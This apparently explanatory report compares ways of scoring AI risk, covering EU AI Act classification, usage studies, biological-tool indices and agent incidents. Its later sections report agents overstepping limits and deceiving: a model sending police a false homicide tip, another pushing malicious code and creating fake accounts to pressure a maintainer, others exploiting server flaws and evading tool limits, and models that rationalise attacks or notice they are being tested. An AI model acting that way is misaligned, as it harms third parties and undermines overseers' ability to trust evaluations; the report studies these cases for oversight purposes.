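| Worst foreseeable use | 1,000 | The provider or regulator: the worst thing people might do with it, and whether it is capable enough to help | Before release |
| Average over actual use | 2.89 | The provider: what people ask for, and what they do with the answers | After release |
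| Number of people reached | A head count, whatever the requests are | The provider: how many people use it, including through other companies' products | After release, or as a forecast |
| Provisional score, revised later | Perhaps 10 at first | The regulator: a sensible starting score. The provider: any evidence that should change it | Before release, then at regular intervals |

Declared purpose is the easiest rule to apply, but its score of 1 leaves out the 100 requests that the provider didn't mention. Those requests account for 1,990 of the 2,890 points in the example, or 69%.

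The worst-case score does not reflect how rare the dangerous request is. An app built for that one crime, whose 1,000 requests were all of the dangerous kind, would also score 1,000. Any other assistant capable of helping the criminal would get the same score, so the regulator would have no way to rank them.

The average takes every request into account:

(900 × 1 + 99 × 10 + 1 × 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 2.89

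About a third of this comes from each kind of request, though no single request scores anywhere near 2.89. Another assistant with 790 harmless requests, 210 hiring requests and no dangerous ones would also average exactly 2.89. It would need checks for discrimination but no special protection against criminals, and the average gives no hint of the difference. A provider can also lower its average by attracting harmless traffic. With 9,000 more harmless requests the average falls to about 1.19, although the assistant influences just as many hiring decisions as before and gives the criminal just as much help. (Scoring harmless requests 0 instead of 1 doesn't fix this. The average then starts at 1.99 and falls to about 0.2.)

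Rare requests also make the average hard to estimate. If the same proportions hold across millions of requests, an auditor who reads 100 of them at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous ones, in which case the auditor would report an average of roughly 1.9. An auditor who found one would report about 12. An auditor would have to read around 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

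Counting users doesn't require reading their requests, but it includes recruiters while leaving out their applicants. If 250 people sent the 1,000 requests, and each hiring request covered 40 applicants, the count leaves out up to 3,960 people.

A 10 that the regulator assumed before release looks the same as a 10 based on a year of reports, so readers can't tell how much of a provisional score is guesswork. Gathering the evidence can also take a long time. After 3,000 requests with no dangerous one among them, the regulator could be about 95% confident that dangerous requests make up less than 1 in 1,000, but they could still add up to a full point to the average. Lowering that limit to a hundredth of a point would take 300,000 requests, again with no dangerous one. In the meantime somebody may commit the crime, and revising the score can't undo it. If the provider has published the model's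 parameters, people can also run it on their own computers, where the provider won't see their requests.

### The Commission's draft rule

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, combine declared purpose with part of the worst-case rule. They start from the provider's materials, including its contracts, terms of service and usage policies. If these present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions", and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", given what the system can do.

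A provider can't avoid a high-risk classification just by excluding a use in its terms of service. If it forbids recruitment in the terms but its advertisements show a recruiter using the system to sort CVs, the system is still high-risk. The European Commission wants any limits on use to be clear, concrete and consistent across everything the provider publishes.

In the example, a provider that advertised its assistant for every kind of office work would see the score rise from 1 to 10, because hiring is on the high-risk list. The score wouldn't rise to 1,000. The Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, so the one dangerous request can't put the assistant in the high-risk tier, however easy it was to foresee. (Once a system is high-risk for some other reason, its provider does have to consider foreseeable misuse when managing the risks.)

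The Act's list of high-risk uses seemed to miss the agent, but the rule could also move it into the high-risk tier. This would happen if its provider sold it as able to handle anything that arrives in an inbox, since that includes job applications.

The provider classifies a system before selling it, without needing usage data, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. That suits the timing of the Act's duties, but some of the European Commission's examples depend on details that the provider of an assistant can't know in advance. One example is software that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and the necessary qualifications, and the software only turns them into a text, it is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the software works out the qualifications from a general description of the job, it is high-risk because the qualifications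 affect who can get the job. An assistant could do either, depending on one line in the recruiter's request.

The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The law firm Jones Day still expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The consultation ended on 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The text was still a draft in September, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

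### Who takes on the duties

An employer can also use an assistant for something that its provider never intended. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's online text, a company other than the original provider takes on the provider's duties if it does one of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
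- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, in such a way that the system becomes high-risk.

The draft rule on multi-purpose systems determines who must do the testing and paperwork as well as which risk tier a system falls into. For example, an employer might use a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants. If the provider sells the assistant for all uses, the rule already puts it in the high-risk tier, so the employer hasn't changed the assistant's purpose and the provider keeps these duties. If the provider has credibly excluded recruitment, the assistant becomes high-risk only when the employer uses it to rank applicants, and the duties move to the employer.

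Normally, the original provider must cooperate with whoever takes over its duties, hand over the necessary information and give reasonable technical access. But Article 25 waives the handover for a provider that has clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. So if an employer ignores a credible exclusion, the statement that keeps the assistant out of the high-risk tier probably also frees its provider from helping. This is arguably fair to the employer, who was warned, but it does little for the applicants.

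It also isn't clear how much an employer has to do before it has changed a system's purpose. A company that builds a recruitment product on the assistant surely has, but a manager who pastes in six CVs is a harder case. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-rights group, has asked the Commission to specify when a deployer becomes a provider in this way. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and they will have to deal with long chains of companies. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes between companies that provide a foundation model, those that train it further, those that integrate it into a product and those that deploy the product. Any of the last three could decide to use it for hiring.

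In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), DLA Piper thinks the draft largely confirms that whoever directs a high-risk use bears the burden, but also creates a presumption against broadly marketed assistants, which complicates matters for their providers. Both points can be true of different assistants, but they are hard to apply to the same one, because Article 25 moves the duties for a changed purpose only if the system wasn't high-risk to begin with.

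### Whether the rule covers nearly every assistant

Most general-purpose assistants are sold as general-purpose assistants. Smith (2026) writes in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that the draft contradicts what some people had assumed about how these assistants would be classified. If nearly all of them become high-risk, the tier will contain both the assistant that recruiters use every day and the one that people mostly ask for recipes. A regulator with 100 hiring tools and 300 assistants in that tier could then tell little from the label about which to inspect.

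*Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), from the software industry group BSA, objects on legal grounds that no provider can block every foreseeable high-risk use of a system that can do many things. BSA argues that the draft would therefore classify systems by capability instead of purpose and erase the Act's distinction between general-purpose and high-risk systems. It wants the Commission to delete the passage on feasible and foreseeable uses, and to rely on Article 25 when a downstream party changes a system's purpose.

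The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) make a related complaint in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). They write that the draft makes intended purpose hard to distinguish from foreseeable misuse, and that nobody can define every hypothetical use in advance. They ask only for sample wording and a checklist. If a provider can avoid the high-risk tier by properly describing its system's limits, it needs to know what a proper description looks like.

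Dantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, replies that the industry is criticizing a rule the Commission didn't write. Dantas sits on the forum that advises the Commission on the Act, as do OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. On this reading, capability makes a system high-risk only when the provider also presents it as able to do anything and fails to limit it properly. That leaves a provider three honest choices: meet the duties for the high-risk parts, meet them for the whole system, or build a version that actually excludes those uses.

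The draft supports Dantas on capability. In a footnote, the European Commission discusses software for judging contract bids. Some bidders may be self-employed, and selecting self-employed people is a high-risk use, but the Commission says the software doesn't become high-risk just because it is "theoretically capable" of evaluating such a bid. This suggests that the draft doesn't use a capability test. The Act also doesn't keep general-purpose and high-risk systems strictly separate. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*, a law firm's copy of the provision with the related recitals, includes a recital stating that general-purpose systems may be used as high-risk systems "by themselves".

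Dantas is less convincing on how easily providers can block a use. Dantas argues that ChatGPT's refusal to explain how to make a bomb shows that its provider can block particular uses. But bomb instructions are recognisable from the words alone. Ranking job applicants consists of reading documents, comparing them with criteria and putting them in order, which is also how someone might choose a builder or a holiday flat. A model that refused whenever it saw a CV would fail the many people who want help with their own, and a recruiter who removed the headings might get the ranking anyway. Providers have the same difficulty with phishing emails, which look like ordinary ones.

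The draft may not require a technical barrier, though. Its text is about how the provider's materials present and limit the system, whereas BSA writes as if a provider had to prevent every high-risk use, and Dantas as if it had to put barriers around them. A provider that removed every mention of recruitment from its advertising, and stated clearly in all its materials that the assistant isn't for choosing employees, could arguably comply with a model that still ranks CVs on request. If so, BSA's worry is exaggerated, but the rule is also weaker than its defenders think.

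The number of assistants in the tier would then depend mostly on how providers market them. DLA Piper notes that many providers now mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions when they sell their products, so under current marketing the tier would be crowded. If they all adopted the same careful exclusion, the tier could be nearly empty a year later, even though recruiters used the assistants much as before. The label would not help a regulator find the assistants that do the most damage in hiring in either case.

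### What usage studies can measure

To find out how a system is used, somebody has to look at what people do with it. OpenAI and Anthropic both published large studies of this in September 2025. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues used language models to sort about 1.1 million conversations into categories, so that no researcher needed to read them. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of the conversations. By the middle of 2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

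These figures suggest that most use is like the 900 harmless requests in the example. They are much less informative about the other 100, for several reasons:

- The study covers consumer accounts, while an employer is more likely to have a business account or a product from another company.
- The categories describe the kind of help, not its consequences. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to work on text that the user supplied, which might be a poem or a pile of job applications.
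- The sample leaves out deleted conversations and banned accounts, and people who misuse an assistant are presumably over-represented in both.
- Very rare uses hardly show up. If one message in a million were dangerous, a sample of 1.1 million would contain about one. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, which would include 18,000.

The *Anthropic Economic Index Report* of that month fills part of the first gap. Appel, McCrory, Tamkin and colleagues examined a million conversations from the Claude app and a million exchanges from the interface that companies use to build Claude into their own software. In 77% of the companies' exchanges, the user or program handed a task over to Claude instead of working on it with Claude, compared with about half in the app. That matters for hiring because a person who talks a decision through with an assistant has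 more chances to notice a mistake than a program that only collects the result.

Even so, Anthropic sees only the conversation, not the product it is part of. An instruction to summarise a CV might come from a recruiter or from the applicant, and Anthropic can't tell from it who got an interview. To protect privacy, the study also drops categories with very few conversations or accounts. This is sensible, but a rare dangerous use would fall into one of those categories.

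A regulator could use studies like these to estimate how often a system is put to each use, at least for the common uses. It would still have to get the harm per use from elsewhere. For hiring, it would have to ask employers, who know whom they rejected but may never have told the provider that they were using its assistant to hire.

### Counting people instead of uses

It is easier to find out how many people use a model than what they use it for. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose a way to measure a model's "reach" so that the Commission can consider it when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Their study is outside advice for the Joint Research Centre and has no legal force. Annex XIII of the Act already uses a similar criterion, presuming a high impact on the EU's market once a model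 has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

They argue that reach matters because some harms, such as those from a model's biases, become a risk to society only when very many people use it. Suppose an assistant gives some people slightly timid advice about asking for a pay rise, so that one user in 100 loses €50 a year. With 10,000 users the total loss is €5,000 a year, and nobody would think of regulating it. With 100 million users it is €50 million. Each request still looks harmless, and a test for dangerous capabilities would miss the problem because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

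In the example of the 1,000 requests, the average leaves out exposure, which reach measures. But reach alone gives the same score to a system that a million people ask for recipes and one that a million people ask about their medication.

Measuring reach also depends on what counts as a user. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes the proposed indicator as the number of people using a model. A provider knows how many accounts it has, but one business account might belong to a company whose own app serves two million people, and only that company can count them. Before release there are no users to count, so the provider can only forecast. A forecast is good enough for a large provider with an established product, but close to useless for a new company whose app might have 500 users in a year or 50 million.

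### How chemical suppliers learn about uses

Chemical companies have long had a similar problem. The maker of a solvent may sell it to a distributor, who sells it to a paint factory, a laboratory and a firm that cleans machine parts. How dangerous the solvent is depends on whether people breathe it in, for how long and with what ventilation, and the maker isn't there to see. The EU's chemicals law of 2006, REACH, deals with this by making information travel in both directions. (The name is an acronym and has nothing to do with the number of people reached.)

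For hazardous substances made or imported in quantities of at least ten tonnes a year, it works roughly like this:

1. The supplier assesses the substance's hazards and works out safe conditions for each use it knows about. It passes these conditions on with the safety data sheet.
2. A customer with a different use can tell the supplier about it in writing.
3. The supplier then assesses that use and adds conditions for it. If it can't support the use for reasons of health or the environment, it has to tell the customer and the European Chemicals Agency why.
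4. A customer who would rather keep the use secret, perhaps because it is a trade secret, can do its own assessment instead, and normally has to report to the agency that it is relying on one.

Customers who use less than a tonne of the substance a year generally don't have to write their own safety report, but they still have to control the risks.

A version for AI could start when a company that builds a hiring product on the general-purpose model tells the provider that the product ranks job applications. The provider could test the model for that use, publish conditions such as a maximum number of applicants per request or a check for bias against older people, or refuse to support the use. A company that didn't want to reveal its plans could do the tests itself and notify the regulator. The score would be provisional in the sense of the fifth rule, but each revision would come from someone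 who knows the use, usually before the product reached any applicants.

The chemicals law divides the work more sensibly than Article 25 does. A customer with an unusual use can build on the supplier's information about hazards, and mainly has to add what it knows about exposure. Under Article 25, an employer that changes an assistant's purpose takes on all the provider's duties, including those that only the original provider can perform well. The chemicals law's exemption for small quantities would also carry over to AI systems. A firm with 200 applicants a year might follow published conditions without writing its own report, while a platform with 2 million would have to write one.

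The comparison works less well for an assistant that anybody can open in a browser. A paint factory uses a solvent for the same purpose for years, and its engineers know that purpose. The user of an assistant may ask for a recipe, a contract and a shortlist of applicants within an hour, without telling anyone that the use has changed. The provider could ask business customers to register any use on the high-risk list, which would identify many of the 99 hiring requests in the example. The person making the dangerous request won't register, so the regulator would have to estimate that part of the risk from what the assistant can do.

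## Whether danger rises with generality

A regulator who can't find out how people will use an assistant might use a rule of thumb that rates systems as riskier the more they can do. The assistant would then rank above the hiring tool, even if no one had read any of its users' requests.

There is a good argument that danger rises with generality in some cases. If system A can do everything system B can, at least as well, and the same people have access to both, then A is at least as hazardous as B for harms that take skill, because anybody who could commit a crime with B could commit it with A. This covers an old model and its improved successor. It doesn't cover a general-purpose model and a protein-design model, because neither can do everything the other can. The general-purpose model writes contracts and code, while the protein-design model may be much better at designing proteins.

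The rule also conflates how many tasks a system can do with how well it does them. The protein-design model does few tasks but does them very well, so biology is a good place to test the rule.

### The Global Risk Index

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, and RAND Europe, part of the American research organisation RAND, published a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools. These are programs, often trained on large biological datasets, that help with work such as designing proteins or developing vaccines. Zakaria (2026), in the presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes how the index team worked:

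1. They divided the field into eight categories, including protein engineering and vaccine design.
2. They searched for tools in those categories and found 1,131.
3. They picked 57 of the most advanced for closer assessment.
4. They rated each of the 57 for capabilities that somebody could misuse, and for maturity and availability, meaning how well developed the tool is and how easily people can get it.
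5. They combined the ratings into a composite score, which put each tool in one of three bands.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools in the top two bands, and the remainder follows by subtraction:

| Band | Tools | Share of the 57 | What the band means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | High concern; the index recommends action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Somebody should follow up case by case |
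| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

The public index doesn't name the 57 tools. In their hackathon paper, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a deliberate precaution. They also note that protein engineering had more tools in need of immediate action than any other category, so the protein-design model comes from the most worrying part of the field.

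The index shows that a narrow tool can deserve the top band. It also shows that narrowness predicts very little, since half of the tools needed no immediate action although all of them were narrow and advanced. (The 57 weren't a random sample, so nobody should conclude that 23% of all 1,131 tools are Red.)

Because availability is part of the score, a tool's rating can rise when its developer publishes the parameters. Grading by use or by capability would not reflect that change. More than 60% of the Red tools (at least eight of the 13) are open source. But as with any composite score, a powerful tool on one locked computer and a weaker tool on thousands of laptops could fall in the same band.

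A scale of general capability would probably have put most of these tools near the bottom. Zakaria says many of them need only modest computing power. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that reporting duties based on compute thresholds may therefore miss the high-risk ones. It adds that a handful of companies make the leading language models, while a fairly large number of research groups in different jurisdictions make biological tools. The 1,131 tools in the index came from 76 countries.

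A Red rating is a judgement about what a tool might help somebody do, not an estimate of how many people will get hurt. Sceptics have doubted that the number is large. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research, found much of it speculative or weak in method, and concluded that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk. That was two years ago, and most of the 57 tools appeared in the 18 months before the index team did its research. Still, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), another RAND report's lead author said in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". A Red rating is consistent with both views if it means that experts should examine the tool soon.

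A more basic problem with using the index as evidence about generality is that it contains no general-purpose models. A regulator can't use it to judge whether a Red protein tool is more dangerous than a leading language model. The index also covers a fast-growing field at only one point in time. RAND is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, to keep assessing new tools as they appear. The observatory will include a calculator in which developers can enter a tool's characteristics and their release plans to get a rating, though RAND stresses that the result won't be a safety certificate.

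### Rating the change and the person separately

RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (February 2026) gives one rating to the biological change that someone might use AI to make and another to the skill of the person trying to make it.

Adding the two ratings together would lose information, as it does with an agent's profile. A grave change that only a few specialists could make might get the same total as a mild one that any biology student could make. A government could deal with the specialists by vetting a few laboratories, but that would do nothing about the students.

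The same method could probably rate a general-purpose model within biology, but it would take much more work. The protein-design model helps with one family of changes, while a general-purpose model might help a little with dozens of them, for users ranging from beginners to professors. With 12 changes and four skill levels, the assessor would have to rate 48 combinations. The assessor could then use the worst of those ratings as the overall rating, much as AI companies do with their capability thresholds.

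A general-purpose model also affects the rating for skill, because a good assistant makes up for some of a beginner's inexperience. The assessor therefore has to rate the person with and without the model, and the difference is what the model adds. Measuring this difference is sensible and would let a regulator compare a general-purpose model with a specialised tool, provided that both could contribute to the same change.

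The method has limited use outside biology. Replacing "biological change" with "harmful outcome" could extend it to fraud or cyberattacks, where skill is also a barrier. But a recruiter needs no skill to reject somebody unfairly with a hiring tool, so every hiring tool on the market would get the maximum rating for skill, and the rating wouldn't distinguish good tools from bad ones.

### When an agent operates a narrow tool

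Many biological tools are hard to use because the user has to choose the right one, prepare the data, set the parameters and interpret errors. This difficulty provides some protection against misuse. The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents built on language models weaken that protection. It used seven leading models and involved no laboratory work.

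Each model answered 61 questions about which tool suits which job. It answered each question three times with a list of 53 tools to choose from and three times without a list, for a total of 366 answers. Of the 61 questions, 32 were about a tool's function in the abstract, and many models got about 80% of these right. The other 29 described a goal within a biological project, and every model did worse on them. The two sets contained different questions, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much harder the context made the task.

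Lee and colleagues then had the agents operate two tools from the index on simple practice tasks. The agents often succeeded, but most didn't every time, and many of the failures came from mishandling data or from mistakes made while working alone. Giving an agent more biological background didn't reliably help. Closed models, whose parameters aren't public, frequently refused requests or had them blocked by a content filter.

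Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may make such tools easier for non-experts to use, and that more targeted testing is warranted. The evidence supports little more than that, because they didn't check whether any of the agents' designs would work, and turning a design into a physical substance takes much more work. The study shows that an agent can do part of the work of operating a tool, which is only one of the barriers.

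The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced AI, took up the same problem in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief dated 31 July 2026. The brief separates two effects. An agent may lower the barrier to entry, so that more people can use existing abilities, and it may raise the ceiling, so that experts can do things nobody could do before. The Forum argues that an agent and a biological tool may together have capabilities that don't show up when evaluators test either one alone. The brief's evidence on what agents can already do comes from the RAND study, so it isn't independent confirmation. Still, it is notable that an industry body wants evaluators to test its members' agents together with other people's tools.

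The Forum's argument comes down to arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 people want to use the protein-design model, and 10 of them are specialists. A specialist operates it correctly nine times in ten, and anyone else one time in 100. On their own, about 19 of the 1,000 will succeed:

10 × 0.9 + 990 × 0.01 = 18.9

The agent can't design proteins by itself, so a test of protein design gives it a score of zero. Now suppose that the agent operates the model on people's behalf and raises the non-specialists' chance to one in two. About 504 people will succeed:

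10 × 0.9 + 990 × 0.5 = 504

No standard way of combining the separate scores gives that result. Adding 18.9 and zero gives 18.9, and so does taking the higher of the two, while multiplying them gives zero. The missing number is how much the agent helps people use this particular tool, and an assessor can only find it by testing the two together. (Most of the 504 would presumably be looking for drugs, so the same figure measures much of the benefit.)

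Adding a fixed amount to a tool's risk score when it is connected to an agent wouldn't solve the problem either. In this example, the agent adds 485 successful users to the protein-design model, but it would add almost none to the hiring tool because any recruiter can already use that tool. The combination can even be safer than the tool alone if people can reach the tool only through an agent that refuses dangerous requests.

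Assessors cannot test every combination. Seven models and 1,131 tools make 7,917 pairs, or nearly 4.5 million combinations if an agent can use two tools in one project. Assessors would have to choose which to test, and separate scores are a reasonable guide to where to start. The two tools in the RAND study came from the part of the index marked for immediate attention. But this approach could miss parts that have low scores separately and are dangerous together.

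Both RAND and the Frontier Model Forum expect the danger to grow as the parts improve. Zakaria also says that the boundaries between biological tools, larger biological models and general-purpose AI are blurring. The database that Manlangit and colleagues used already lists some well-known protein models as "general purpose". That label fits by the standards of protein research, but none of these models can do unrelated tasks such as drafting an email.

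### The European Union's rule for combined systems

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat AI systems that work in combination as one system when deciding whether it is high-risk. If a developer split a hiring tool into one program that copies facts from job applications into a table and another that sorts tables by any column, each would look like clerical software on its own, but together they would rank applicants. Classifying each program separately would let the developer avoid the high-risk tier by splitting the tool.

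The rule works less well for the agent and the protein-design model. It rightly has the regulator classify the two as a combined system, but the regulator still classifies that system by purpose, which is the wrong test for this pair. Drug research isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the combined system would be classed as no riskier than its parts, even if the agent made the model much easier to use.

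It also needs someone to be responsible for the combination. If a company sells the agent and the protein-design model as one product, that company can test them together. But an agent can also find a tool online, install it and use it to complete a user's request. The agent's provider and the scientists who published the tool may never have heard of each other's work. A duty to assess the combination before sale can't do much in such cases, because no one sells the agent and the tool together.

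### A false tip from a small model

When an agent operates a biological tool, the danger still comes mostly from what a person wants. Agents can also cause trouble that nobody asked for, and several cases became known in 2026.

On 9 October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and evading the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers these cases much less severe than earlier ones in its cybersecurity tests.

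On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the model's automated task as making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One of the pages was about the homicide and had a form for tips from the public. The model used the form to report seeing somebody who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

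According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam and no detective followed it up, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

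Sending the tip took hardly any skill beyond using a web browser and writing a paragraph of plausible English, so no one could have foreseen it from a scale of capability. In a chat window, the same model could have written the same paragraph, but a person would have had to decide whether to send it to the police. The model could send the tip itself because it had access to a live form and enough autonomy to use it without asking.

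Generality did play a part, though. The hiring tool will never come across a police form because it only sees job applications, and its developer can work through the situations it might face. An agent that works on random web pages will meet situations that nobody has thought of. The instructions for this task included five sensible prohibitions but lacked a sixth that was needed. A broad system therefore has more ways to go wrong, which supports the rule of thumb up to a point. But this kind of breadth comes largely from where people let the system operate, and they can restrict that without changing the model.

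### A capable model and its successors

A more serious case involved a much more capable model, Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a cybersecurity puzzle on a simulated network, deliberately leaving the internet connected and some safety filters off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

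Unlike the false tip, this took considerable skill, and a small model would probably not have got as far. So capability matters for agents that take actions, because it affects how bad the outcome can be. The evidence is mixed on whether it also makes bad behaviour more likely.

In October AISI reported that, when it replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. If danger simply rose with capability, the newer models should have attacked more often. But they also mentioned more often that they were in a test, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains it. If training explains it, a newer model could reasonably sit lower on the scale than an older, weaker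 one, but if test awareness does, the models might behave worse in ordinary use than the results suggest.

By contrast, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Another language model simulated everything in these tests, and AISI had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks. The results therefore show what the model attempts without those filters, not what a customer would get.

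Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that being able to recognise harm doesn't reliably stop a capable model from attacking. In their simulations, Mythos 5 often concluded in its written reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so it would have done well on a test of whether it knows right from wrong. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

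### Why the incidents don't give a rate

To put an agent on a scale of expected harm, a regulator needs to know how often it misbehaves as well as how badly. Reported incidents may not give a reliable estimate of how often it does.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of AISI's 43 runs with the model (21%). With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. AISI's *Incident Report* counts ten such runs out of 122 across several models, or 8%. If both counts cover the same runs, the other models together took such actions in one of 79 runs, or about 1%. None of these figures measures how often an agent would do so during an everyday task, such as booking a holiday, with its filters on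 and no puzzle to solve.

Larger samples have a different problem, which is that somebody has to choose what to divide by. In September Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said that the tests were simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company searched its records. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three of the incidents. The fourth was in a set that this scan had missed. A later scan of 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million for closer review and found the same four and nothing else as serious. The implied rates are far apart:

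| Transcripts counted | Number | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests in the original scan | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts picked out for closer review | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider scan | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

If a million people each gave the agent ten tasks a day, it would perform 3.65 billion tasks a year. It would then cause about 78,000 serious incidents a year at the highest of these rates, about 1,600 at the middle rate and about 30 at the lowest. The hiring tool on a large platform wrongly rejects 20,000 people a year. The agent could therefore rank well above or far below the hiring tool on the number of incidents alone, without considering how bad each one is.

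The number of web pages Claude Haiku 4.5 visited for that task is unknown, so nobody can tell whether one false tip was a rare event or something to expect every week. The tip therefore isn't evidence that small models misbehave more or less than large ones.

The number of published incidents also depends on which companies look for them. Anthropic found its fourth case only because it was collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group, and it then searched hundreds of millions more transcripts. A company that never searched would have nothing to report and would look safer. Regulators could get usable failure rates by running different agents on the same tasks, with the same access and the safeguards that customers get, often enough to see rare failures. Until then, an agent's permissions are much easier to establish than its failure rate. An inspector can find out in an afternoon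 whether the agent has a payment card, what its spending limit is, and whether a person has to approve what it sends.
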